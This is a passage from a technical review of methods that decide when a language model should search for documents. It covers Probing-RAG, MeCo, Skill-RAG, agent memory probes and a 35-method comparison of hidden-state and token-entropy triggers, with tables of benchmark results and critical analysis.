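| Search once every time | 27.4% | 14.0% | 2,500 | 32.4% | 19.4% |
| Ask the model whether to search | 23.7% | 20.2% | 2,345 | 31.8% | 20.0% |
| FLARE | 21.3% | 11.8% | 5,317 | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| DRAGIN | 25.1% | 22.4% | 13,570 | 28.1% | 21.2% |
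| Adaptive-RAG | 26.8% | 14.0% | 3,068 | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| Probing-RAG | 35.8% | 22.8% | 1,988 | 34.7% | 23.0% |

Probing-RAG has the best average in every column, but the size of its lead over DRAGIN with Gemma-2B depends on the grading. The lead is 10.7 points by accuracy but only 0.4 points, or 11 answers out of 2,500, by exact match. Accuracy accepts some longer answers that exact match rejects. Asked which armed service the actor Leslie Nielsen trained in, Probing-RAG answered "Royal Canadian Air Force" and DRAGIN answered "Royal Canadian". Both counted as accurate, but only DRAGIN's answer exactly matched the reference, "Royal Canadian", even though Probing-RAG's was better. Baek and colleagues explain that DRAGIN searches more than five times for a typical question and takes short answers from the documents, which helps it match the reference. Probing-RAG's improvement over never searching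 depends less on the grading, at 6.6 points by accuracy and 3.8 by exact match.

Probing-RAG answered 57% of the questions without searching, searched once for 20% and more than once for 22%. It made far fewer searches than DRAGIN or FLARE, but only 20% fewer than a system that searches once per question. About three-quarters of its searches were for the questions that needed more than one.

The 57% acceptance rate for first drafts is surprisingly high, because Gemma-2B answers only 29% of the questions correctly without documents. Even if the system accepted every correct first draft, it must also have accepted wrong ones for at least 28% of all questions, so about half or more of the first drafts it accepted were wrong. One likely cause is that only half the drafts in the probes' training set were wrong, compared with about 71% of first drafts in the test.

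Raising the threshold θ would partly correct for this, and raising it from −2 to 2 did increase average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.2%. But the best setting varied between datasets. Over the same range, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 38.9% on Natural Questions and fell from 44.3% to 41.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A company using such a system would have to tune θ on questions like those its users ask.

### Answers spoiled by needless searches

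For Gemma-2B, searching once for every question lowered accuracy by 1.7 points compared with never searching. To measure this harm directly, Baek and colleagues ran each retrieval method on questions that the model had answered correctly without documents. The table shows the share of these answers that became wrong.

| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
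|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search once every time | 26.2% | 24.0% | 18.0% | 29.6% | 15.0% |
| FLARE | 25.6% | 23.6% | 16.2% | 31.2% | 27.2% |
| DRAGIN | 24.8% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| Adaptive-RAG | 17.0% | 23.4% | 14.0% | 25.4% | 6.8% |
| Probing-RAG | 9.4% | 7.4% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

For example, one question asked who sang the original version of "True Colors". Probing-RAG accepted the first draft, which correctly named Cyndi Lauper. Adaptive-RAG searched once and retrieved a passage about a different song of the same name by the producer Zedd, and the model answered "Kesha", who sings on one version of that song. The passage matched the words of the question well, so a better keyword search might not have prevented the error. DRAGIN searched seven times and still answered correctly, so more searching doesn't always cause such mistakes.

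This test favours methods that seldom search, because it counts the correct answers that retrieval turns wrong but not the wrong answers that retrieval would have corrected. A system that never searched would therefore do perfectly on it. The test shows that Probing-RAG avoids much of the harm from retrieval, but accuracy on all questions is needed to show whether it also keeps the benefit.

How much harm searching does depends on the model. Searching every time lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy but raised Mistral-7B's by 8 points. Probing-RAG's lead over searching every time was 8.4 points with Gemma-2B and only 2.3 with Mistral-7B. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) reran Probing-RAG in *Skill-RAG* with a larger and newer model, Gemma2-9B. Averaged over the five datasets, its lead was 2.1 points (42.4% against 40.3%). It was still well ahead on the three datasets used to train the probes, but behind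 on the other two. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 38.9%, compared with 44.5% for never searching. The large gain with Gemma-2B may partly reflect how badly a very small model handles irrelevant passages, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than size.

### Better decisions or better queries

Baek and colleagues attribute Probing-RAG's lead to avoiding redundant searches, but the systems also use different queries. Probing-RAG's query contains the question, the draft answer and the answer's rationale. The system that always searches once does so before the model has written anything, so its query can contain only the question. Adaptive-RAG's single searches also use only the question, according to Jeong and colleagues, though its repeated searches may add earlier answers and passages.

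The other two baselines do use generated text in their queries. FLARE searches with the sentence the model has just drafted, minus its low-probability words. *DRAGIN* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) builds its query from the words the model attends to most at the point where it is uncertain. Neither query is a complete draft answer, and both systems interrupt the model as it writes, so comparisons with them don't isolate the effect of the decision either.

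Adding a draft to the query can improve a search even when the draft is wrong. *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (2023) presents a system that does this for every question, without first deciding whether to search. The argument is that the model's output indicates what information the answer needs. If a user asks where the director of *Jaws* was born, a draft will probably include the name Steven Spielberg, which isn't in the question but is on the page with the answer.

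A wrong draft can also mislead the search. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FLARE, gives the example of a model writing that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching with that sentence may return pages about the wrong university, so FLARE removes doubtful words before searching. Probing-RAG keeps the whole draft in its query, even though it searches only when its probes predict that the draft is wrong.

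A rough calculation suggests that better decisions about when to search cannot explain all of Probing-RAG's gain. On HotpotQA, Gemma-2B answered 28.0% of questions correctly without documents. If one search spoiled 26.2% of those correct answers, as in the test above, the model would still have answered 20.7% of all questions correctly. Accuracy with one search was 28.2%, so the search would have corrected the answers to about 7.5% of questions. A system that ran the same search only when it helped would reach 35.5% (28.0 + 7.5), which is below Probing-RAG's 39.4%.

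The same calculation gives the following limits for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Never search | Search once every time | Same search, perfect decisions (estimate) | Probing-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.0% | 28.2% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Natural Questions | 24.6% | 26.0% | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| TriviaQA | 45.4% | 38.8% | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| MuSiQue | 4.8% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 43.6% |

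Probing-RAG exceeds the limit on four of the five datasets, even though its probes are far from perfect. Its different queries, its repeated searches or both must have corrected answers that a single search with the question alone did not. The estimates are approximate because the rates of spoiled answers came from a separate set of questions. But the gaps on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA are between 3 and 5 points, so small errors in those rates would not close them.

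Running Probing-RAG so that it always searches, with the same draft in the query, would show how much its decisions about when to search contribute. Yao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SeaKR and found that choosing when to search added little. Baek and colleagues' best evidence that the decisions matter is a correlation of 0.93 between probe accuracy and answer accuracy across settings with different thresholds and numbers of layers. However, average answer accuracy varied by only about two points across these settings. The decisions probably account for some, but not all, of Probing-RAG's 8.4-point lead over searching every time.

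Probing-RAG also uses extra computation to reduce searches, because it writes a full draft before deciding whether to search and another after each search. With 2,500 questions and 1,988 searches, Gemma-2B may have written as many as 4,488 drafts. Searching once for every question requires 2,500 drafts and 2,500 searches, so Probing-RAG ran 512 fewer searches but wrote up to 1,988 more drafts. The first draft becomes the answer if it passes the check, but otherwise the user has waited for a draft that the system discards. A probe that reads only the question could avoid some of this delay by sending the questions that most obviously need retrieval straight to the search engine.

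### MeCo: overriding the model's own request

MeCo, short for "meta-cognition trigger", also combines the model's output with its hidden states, but it needs only one word of output. In *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ask the model whether it needs a tool for a user's request. The model replies "Yes" or "No" and adds a brief explanation. A probe reads the hidden state at the "Yes" or "No", in one layer near the end of the network, and the system uses the probe's score to accept or reverse the reply.

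The probe's training doesn't involve grading any answers:

1. Collect requests with short explanations of why they do or don't need a tool, written by a stronger model.
2. Put each explanation after two different instructions. One tells the model that it is an assistant with strong "meta-cognition", aware of its own limitations, and the other that it has weak meta-cognition and struggles to assess them.
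3. Save the hidden state after each word of the explanation under both instructions, and subtract one from the other.
4. Find the direction that accounts for most of the variation in these differences, known as the first principal component. A new hidden state's position along that direction is its score.

Each word of an explanation gives a pair of hidden states, so fewer than ten requests supply 256 training pairs. The probe distinguished the two instructions almost perfectly on new examples. But this shows only that hidden states differ when the model is given different instructions. The direction could reflect how a model writes when told to be self-aware rather than what it knows.

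A better test is whether the score improves decisions. The hidden state depends on whether the reply is "Yes" or "No", so scores for the two aren't comparable, and MeCo uses a separate threshold for each. Correct "Yes" replies tend to score higher than incorrect ones, and the reverse is true for "No" replies. MeCo therefore reverses a "Yes" that scores below its threshold or a "No" that scores above its threshold.

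The table shows how often MeCo and two other methods made the decision that the benchmark counts as correct. One of these methods accepts the model's reply as given, and the other applies a threshold to the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Metatool contains 1,040 requests, some of which need tools. The retrieval test, which Li and colleagues built, has 300 questions. None of the prompts in this comparison included examples.

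| Test and model | Model's reply | Probability of "Yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metatool, Llama 3 8B | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Metatool, Llama 3 70B | 68.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% |
| Metatool, Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| Retrieval, Llama 3 8B | 63.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Retrieval, Mistral 7B | 84.0% | 84.0% | 86.0% |

On Metatool, MeCo clearly improved on the token probabilities for both Llama models, but its lead was smaller in other conditions. With Llama 3 8B, the lead fell from 11.3 points to 1.5 when Li and colleagues added examples and reasons for using tools to the prompt. It was also 1.5 points when they fine-tuned the model on 4,000 decisions about tools and left the examples out of the prompt. For retrieval, the lead was only one or two points, so most of Llama's improvement could have come from setting a threshold on the probability of "Yes".

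The retrieval test is also easier than real use. The questions that need a search come from recent news, and the others concern common facts, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun. A system could do well by recognising news, without detecting which facts the model has learned. The test includes no obscure but long-established facts, where detecting this would matter most.

The labels are the same for every model, so a model that knows more can score lower. GPT-4-Turbo scored 84% on the retrieval test, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 86%. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4-Turbo had more recent information and therefore asked to search less often. Some of the Metatool labels are also doubtful. One example in the longer prompt labels a question about the current weather in London as needing no tool. Li and colleagues measured only the decisions, so their results don't show whether MeCo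 would make the final answers more accurate.

### Skill-RAG: choosing how to search

Skill-RAG keeps Probing-RAG's method of checking drafts but changes what happens after a failed search. After the first draft and after each search, the probes read the hidden states of the rationale and answer in the last two-thirds of the network's layers, and the system averages their predicted probabilities. Wei and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 examples from the same three datasets as Probing-RAG.

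If a draft written with documents still fails, a prompt asks the language model to examine the question, the failed draft and the retrieved passages. The model then chooses one of four actions, which Wei and colleagues call skills:

- rewrite the query in words more likely to appear in the documents;
- split a multi-hop question into smaller ones;
- identify the missing information and search for it specifically;
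- stop, because more searching is unlikely to help.

One test question asks when the new *My Hero Academia* film comes out, and the expected answer is 5 July 2018, the date of its Japanese premiere. The first search returned a passage about the American release that September. Probing-RAG then added earlier text to its query, and the second search returned pages about a Japanese rock band. The third search was no better. Skill-RAG instead rewrote the query as "My Hero Academia Two Heroes Japan release date 2018" and found the date. The probes in both systems had correctly indicated that the answer was still wrong, so the different results came from the next query.

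The table shows accuracy with Gemma2-9B.

| Dataset | Search once every time | Probing-RAG | Skill-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.6% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Natural Questions | 40.7% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| TriviaQA | 59.3% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| MuSiQue | 15.2% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.8% | 38.9% | 52.5% |
| Average | 40.3% | 42.4% | 46.8% |

Skill-RAG scored only slightly higher than Probing-RAG on the three datasets used for training, but 6.1 points higher on MuSiQue and 13.6 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Wei and colleagues conclude that choosing a skill generalises better to unfamiliar datasets than probing alone. Another explanation is that MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA consist of multi-hop questions, which are easier to answer when split up. However, Skill-RAG gained only 1.4 points on HotpotQA, which also has multi-hop questions, so neither explanation fits the results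 perfectly.

By exact match, the average rose only from 30.1% to 31.0%, and DRAGIN beat both systems with 32.7%. As with Probing-RAG, much of the advantage depends on scoring that accepts longer answers. The experiment also doesn't show how much the probes contribute, since Skill-RAG and Probing-RAG both have them. A system that always searched and then chose a skill might do nearly as well. Still, the results suggest that once a system has a reasonable trigger, improving the query can help more than improving the trigger.

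### Deciding when an agent needs its own history

An AI agent working on a long task can accumulate more text than it can process efficiently. It may have to compress old steps into summaries and fetch details from them later. This fetching is retrieval from the agent's own history instead of an outside document collection. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe can predict both needs just before the agent's next action.

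Wang and colleagues used 72,912 decision points from 2,521 agent runs on 600 questions. Another language model marked the points where the agent should compress its history or recall something from it. Wang and colleagues ran the text available at each point through Qwen3.5-9B, saved the final hidden state of the last token, and trained one linear probe for compression and one for recall. They kept all the decision points for a question in the same data split, so no probe was tested on a question it was trained on.

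They also trained classifiers on simpler information, such as the length of the history, the number of turns so far and the type of the last tool. Two further controls used only the text of the task and the two most recent steps, represented with TF-IDF or an embedding. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Input | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Length, turns and last tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
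| Recent text, TF-IDF | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Recent text, embedding | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Hidden state, recent text only | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Hidden state, full history | 0.831 | 0.765 |

Length already predicts well when to compress, so the hidden state adds only moderately. For recall, which is closer to the decision to search, the simpler information was barely better than guessing. Comparing the full-history probe with the text controls would be unfair because the probe had access to about four times as much text. In the fairer comparison in the table's fifth row, the hidden state with only the recent text still gave an AUROC of 0.761 for recall, far above either text control.

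This is good evidence that the hidden state contains more than the topic or the length of the run, but weaker evidence that it represents what the agent has forgotten. The labels are another model's judgments of what the agent needed, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether recalling something at those points improved the result. A model that can interpret the task could match the annotator's labels simply because both models process the same kind of text. The scores also varied considerably between random splits of the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.067 for recall.

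For recall, the last token gave an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.696 for an average over the whole input. Probing-RAG uses an average, but only over the draft, where nearly every token concerns the answer. In a long agent history, most tokens come from old steps that may be irrelevant to the next one.

Wang and colleagues then built PaMER, a system in which Qwen3.5-9B reads the recent history of a separate agent, so it works even when the agent's own hidden states are unavailable. Five probes predict whether to compress, and PaMER does so when at least three exceed their thresholds. On 260 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, PaMER reduced the tokens used per task from 2.69 million to 0.72 million, while the average score fell slightly, from 69.9 to 69.4. A version that also restores selected original steps scored 71.6 with 0.76 million tokens. On a subset of 40 tasks, PaMER raised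 the score of MiMo-V2.5 from 52.9 to 61.7 but lowered that of GPT-5.6-Luna from 57.2 to 54.9.

These savings come from compression, and PaMER doesn't use the recall probe. Whenever stored summaries are available, it fetches the three most similar to the current task and recent steps, except in the request that has just triggered a compression. In a separate test, removing this retrieval lowered the score from 70.0 to 63.7, so the stored history is useful. Using the recall probe to decide when to fetch summaries might save tokens without losing those points, but this hasn't been tested.

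## Hidden states against token entropy: a comparison of 35 methods

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own systems, with models and baselines they chose. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods using the same language model and search engine. The methods include SeaKR, which scores how much the hidden states differ across repeated answers, and several measures of token entropy.

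### How the study works

Eight of the methods are complete retrieval systems. They are SeaKR, FLARE, DRAGIN, IRCoT, Adaptive-RAG and three versions of Rowen, which searches when answers differ between English and Chinese or between two language models. The other 27 are uncertainty measures, which only produce a score for a closed-book answer. Sixteen of these use token probabilities, seven compare sampled answers, three use hidden states, and one combines all the others.

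Moskvoretskii and colleagues turned each uncertainty measure into a search trigger as follows:

1. Have the model answer a set of training questions without documents, and compute the measure for each answer.
2. Train five simple classifiers, including a plain threshold and a small neural network, to decide from the score whether to search.
3. Apply the classifiers to the test questions. When a classifier decides to search, retrieve passages once and have the model answer again.
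4. Report the result of the best classifier.

Reporting the best of five gives the uncertainty measures a slight advantage, since the retrieval systems mostly kept their published settings.

The comparison tested Llama 3.1 8B with keyword search over Wikipedia on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA contain single-hop questions, which need only one fact, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain multi-hop questions.

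The study separately measures answer quality, the number of searches and model calls per question, and what it calls self-knowledge. Answer quality is mainly the share of final answers that contain the reference answer. Self-knowledge is how well a method predicts whether the model's closed-book answer is correct. Its metrics include AUROC and decision accuracy, which is the share of questions for which the method correctly predicts whether the model can answer.

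### Ranking the questions

The table gives the AUROCs of SeaKR, mean token entropy and Adaptive-RAG, whose classifier reads only the text of the question.

| Dataset | SeaKR | Mean token entropy | Adaptive-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| SQuAD | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
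| MuSiQue | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

SeaKR ranked the single-hop questions slightly better than entropy did, and the multi-hop questions much worse. With 500 questions per dataset, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so SeaKR's leads on Natural Questions and SQuAD could easily be due to chance. Its lead on TriviaQA is more convincing. Its deficits on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA are too large to be due to chance.

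Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that internal states work best for simple questions and trained classifiers like Adaptive-RAG's work best for complex ones. The claim about complex questions holds only among the eight retrieval systems. Mean token entropy clearly beat Adaptive-RAG on HotpotQA and matched it on MuSiQue.

### Why multi-hop questions may reverse the order

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that hidden states may contain little information about whether a model can answer a complex question. But SeaKR's uncertainty score did contain some information on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its AUROC was 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the score tended to be higher for questions that the model answered correctly.

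The cause may be that SeaKR scores the next sentence of the model's reasoning, while the study's label depends on the final answer. Suppose a question asks in which city the composer of *The Planets* went to school. All 20 samples of the first sentence might correctly name Gustav Holst, giving a low score, but the model might then guess the wrong city. For a question about which of two obscure directors was born first, the samples would give many different birth dates and the score would be high, but a guess would still be right half the time. A dataset with enough questions of both kinds could reverse the ranking. 2WikiMultiHopQA does include many comparisons like the second example, but confirming the explanation would require separate results for each question type.

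The hidden states themselves don't seem to be the problem, because a trained probe can predict closed-book errors on multi-hop questions about as well as on single-hop ones. Sun and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-4B on 250 questions from each of several datasets and tested them on another 250. The AUROC was 0.803 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.798 on HotpotQA, which are multi-hop, compared with 0.746 on Natural Questions and 0.835 on TriviaQA, which are single-hop. Only MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, was much harder, at 0.640. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a different model, so their entropy scores can't be compared directly with these figures.

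### Decision accuracy and base rates

SeaKR ranked the TriviaQA questions well but decided poorly when to search. It averaged exactly one search per question on all three single-hop datasets, where one search is its limit, so it searched for every question, in effect always predicting "does not know". On TriviaQA, that prediction is right for the 36.4% of questions that Llama answered wrongly without documents, and SeaKR's decision accuracy was 36%. Always predicting "knows" would have scored 63.6%.

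The table compares decision accuracy with the share of closed-book answers that are wrong, which is the accuracy a method would get by always predicting "does not know".

| Dataset | Always "does not know" | SeaKR | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.4% | 55% | 61% |
| SQuAD | 82.4% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 36.4% | 36% | 72% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2% | 68% | 68% |
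| HotpotQA | 71.4% | 71% | 72% |
| MuSiQue | 89.4% | 89% | 90% |

SeaKR gave the same verdict for every question in both MuSiQue and TriviaQA, so its accuracy of 89% on MuSiQue and 36% on TriviaQA reflects only how often Llama answered correctly on each dataset. Llama answered only 10.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly, so predicting that every question needs retrieval is right about 89% of the time. Mean token entropy's 90% on MuSiQue is therefore also almost entirely due to the base rate. Mean token entropy clearly beat the better of the two constant predictions (always retrieve or never retrieve) only on Natural Questions, by about 6 points, and on TriviaQA, by about 8.

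SeaKR's threshold came from tests with LLaMA-2, and another model's scores may fall in a different range. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried other thresholds but kept the original because it gave the best results. Even after they tuned SeaKR on each dataset, it averaged one search per single-hop question. This makes sense if they chose settings by answer accuracy alone, because skipping a harmless search doesn't raise accuracy. SeaKR's searches may be less harmful because it re-ranks the passages. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 65.6%, against 61.0% for an ordinary search on every question.

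Another weakness of decision accuracy in this study is that, for some systems, the recorded verdict doesn't describe what the system did. Rowen's figures match those of a constant "knows" verdict, although Rowen searched seven to ten times per question.

### Answer accuracy and cost

The next table averages the results over the three single-hop and the three multi-hop datasets. The ideal trigger starts a search exactly when the closed-book answer is wrong.

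| Method | Single-hop: accuracy | Single-hop: model calls | Single-hop: searches | Multi-hop: accuracy | Multi-hop: model calls | Multi-hop: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% | 1.0 | 0 | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 45.1% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 34.3% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 4.3 | 2.1 | 34.0% | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| SeaKR | 44.3% | 14.6 | 1.0 | 31.3% | 11.5 | 2.2 |
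| Mean token entropy | 48.7% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 29.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ideal trigger | 56.8% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

On single-hop questions, mean token entropy was more accurate than SeaKR and used about an eighth as many model calls. The difference in speed is smaller than the number of calls suggests, because SeaKR generates its samples in parallel. SeaKR took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 18 for DRAGIN and 36 for IRCoT, but computing all 27 uncertainty measures together took less than an hour.

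On multi-hop questions, the entropy trigger searched for 97% of the questions, which is almost the same as always searching once. The systems that can search repeatedly were more accurate, but across the methods, answer accuracy was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with AUROC, which measures how well a method recognises what the model knows. DRAGIN, for example, had the highest accuracy of all the methods on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, although its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58 on every dataset, close to guessing. DRAGIN's success may depend on the model. With the OLMo-2 models that *QuCo-RAG* tested, it scored only 17.5% to 19.5% by exact match on HotpotQA, well below a single search.

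The entropy trigger achieved little of the possible benefit. On TriviaQA, where never searching is better than always searching, using mean token entropy gained seven correct answers out of 500 questions over never searching, while the ideal trigger would gain 50. On Natural Questions, where always searching is better, it gained one of a possible 56. A few other measures did better, but none gained more than 13 correct answers over the better of these two policies on either dataset.

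Most of the ideal trigger's searches also fail to produce a correct answer, as in Huang and colleagues' PopQA test. On Natural Questions, it searches for 55% of the questions, but accuracy is only 16 points higher than with no searching.

### The three hidden-state measures

Apart from SeaKR and the combined measure, the study's hidden-state methods are all variants of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a hidden state is. It takes the average *μ* of the hidden states from training questions and their covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers in them vary together. The distance of a new hidden state *h* is

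*d*(*h*) = √((*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)).

If the numbers vary independently, the distance is measured in standard deviations. A hidden state that is 3 standard deviations from the average in one number and 1 in another has a distance of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. A robust version first averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens and reduces them to fewer dimensions. A relative version subtracts the distance from hidden states for general web text, so that text that is unusual in general doesn't count as unusual for the task.

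None of the three is a supervised probe. The classifier that makes the final decision learns from labelled questions, but its only input is the distance, which can leave out the information a probe would use. If right answers lie on one side of the average and wrong answers equally far on the other, a linear probe separates them perfectly, but their distances are the same. The distance can also be low for a question the model can't answer, since a question about an obscure director may resemble the training questions in every other respect.

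These measures hardly distinguished between questions within a dataset. They triggered searches for 95% to 100% of the questions on five datasets and for at most 8% on TriviaQA. In effect, the classifiers had learned whether always searching or never searching suited each dataset better.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured the complexity of the functions that a logistic regression can form from each measure. One test, Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the classifier can fit random labels for the questions, since a classifier that fits noise well may learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Another measures how steeply the training loss curves upward around the best weights. The hidden-state measures were the most complex on both tests, and their results also depended heavily on the choice of classifier. The relative distance ranked 15th of the 27 measures on average with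 its best classifier, but its average rank fell to 23.5 across all five classifiers.

They conclude that hidden-state measures are harder to generalise. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The curvature of a logistic regression's loss grows with the square of its input's scale, so a measure with large values looks more complex unless all the measures are on the same scale. The finding also may not apply to probes, whose complexity depends on how many weights they have and how strongly training restricts them.

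### Training on one dataset and testing on another

To test transfer, the researchers trained each measure's classifier on one dataset and applied it to each of the others. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value. The average change was almost zero for mean token entropy, and the plain Mahalanobis distance had the best average change of all 27 measures, a gain of 0.8%.

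That stability is not good evidence that the Mahalanobis distance measures the same thing on every dataset. A trigger that searches for nearly every question loses little when it moves between datasets where searching is usually the better policy. On TriviaQA, where it isn't, all 27 measures lost accuracy after transfer. On MuSiQue they all gained, because always searching is slightly worse there than never searching, and triggers trained elsewhere skipped some of the searches. (The largest gain, 9.6%, is only about five questions.)

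Decision accuracy fell more, with larger losses in some pairs and gains in none, and the triggers tended to search more often than before. Different base rates explain much of this. A classifier trained on MuSiQue learns that the model is nearly always wrong, so it will trigger a search for most TriviaQA questions even though Llama can answer nearly two-thirds of them.

For token entropy, these problems affect only the threshold. The entropy formula has no parameters learned from the training questions, so it ranks the test questions the same way whichever dataset was used to set the threshold. A probe also learns its direction from the training questions, so a change of dataset can damage both its ranking and its threshold.

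### Trained probes against token probabilities

The study therefore provides little evidence about probes trained on right and wrong answers. It also leaves out CtrlA and UAR, which the survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists alongside SeaKR as systems that use internal states to decide when to search. Trained probes can do well in-domain. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.868 for logistic regressions on hidden states. This is higher than any figure in the 35-method study, but the models and questions were different.

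Recent comparisons with token probabilities mostly favour hidden states, but none is exactly the test needed for deciding when to retrieve. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared how well a trained probe and the entropy of the first token predicted that none of six answers would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.15 higher for a LLaMA model and 0.11 higher for a Gemma model, but for Qwen the two were nearly equal, at 0.877 and 0.879. Combining them for Qwen beat entropy alone by 0.07, so each contained information that the other lacked. Entropy did especially badly for LLaMA and Gemma when the comparison included questions the model had declined to answer, probably because stock refusals begin with predictable words.

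Hidden states can also be useful without training. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask the model whether it can answer a question, compute the probability of "Yes" at every layer and token, and take a weighted average that favours the last layer and token. With their settings, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight and the one before it about 27%. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, their method had an AUROC of 0.687, against 0.585 for predictive entropy. On GSM8K, entropy was slightly better, at 0.661 against 0.657. This comparison is easier for hidden states than the one in the 35-method study, because Chen, de Melo and colleagues adapted the entropy measures to work before the model has written an answer. They acknowledge that their method still performs worse than measures that use the answer. They also used it to decide when to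 retrieve documents, but compared it with constant policies, not with entropy.

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing the retrieval decision itself, by letting different signals control the same model's tool calls. With about 0.76 calls per task, the hidden-state probe reached 90.4% accuracy, while the probability that the model's first token would begin a tool call reached 85.6%. A third signal, the probability that the model would answer "No" when asked whether it could manage without tools, reached 87.1%. However, many of these tasks don't involve looking anything up, and the probability of calling a tool is a different measure from the entropy of an answer.

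The tests with actual searches compare the probe only with different prompts. On 250 HotpotQA questions, the probe halved Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404 and raised its accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. A prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches further, to 367, and left accuracy unchanged at 26.0%. The reduction in searches therefore didn't require a probe, though the probe did produce seven more correct answers than that prompt.

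Training can also make the model's output a better signal. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and used that confidence to trigger a single search. On 500 questions from each of five datasets, this trigger searched for 48.1% of the questions and outperformed FLARE, DRAGIN and the method of Moskvoretskii and colleagues. The comparison included no hidden-state probe, but it suggests that some of a probe's advantage over raw entropy may come from having labelled examples. Question difficulty may explain another part of that advantage. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies reasoning tasks, hidden states early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty.

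*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) compares trained detectors with 23 others on five of the six datasets that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used, but it measures how well they detect wrong answers, not how well they decide when to search. A direct test of that decision would be easy to add to the 35-method study, whose code and data are public. Researchers could train a probe on Llama's hidden states for the same training questions, then run both the probe's score and mean token entropy through the same classifiers, with the same search engine.

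## Predicting whether retrieval will improve the answer

Token entropy and most trained probes estimate whether the model's answer without retrieval is wrong, but not whether retrieved documents would correct it. Dado and colleagues therefore predict retrieval gain, which is how much retrieval would improve the answer. Their predictor, Internal Prober, uses a model's hidden states to estimate the quality of its answer with and without retrieved documents.

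They tested it on Falcon 3 and Llama 3.1, in versions with 8 to 10 billion parameters, using Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They retrieved passages from Wikipedia with BM25, a standard keyword search, and with E5, a dense retriever that turns questions and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

### Measuring the gain

Dado and colleagues define retrieval gain as the logarithm of a ratio:

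gain = log(*Q*(with documents) / *Q*(without documents)),

where *Q* is the quality of the model's answer compared with a reference answer. Suppose a model guesses a senator's birthplace and scores 0.2, then reads the right page and scores 0.8. With natural logarithms, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39.

The gain can be negative. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) asked Llama 3 8B who had won the most NBA MVP awards. The model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without documents, but answered incorrectly when given a relevant passage that described a player who had won the award a record six times without naming him. If its score fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the gain would be log(1/3), or about −1.10.

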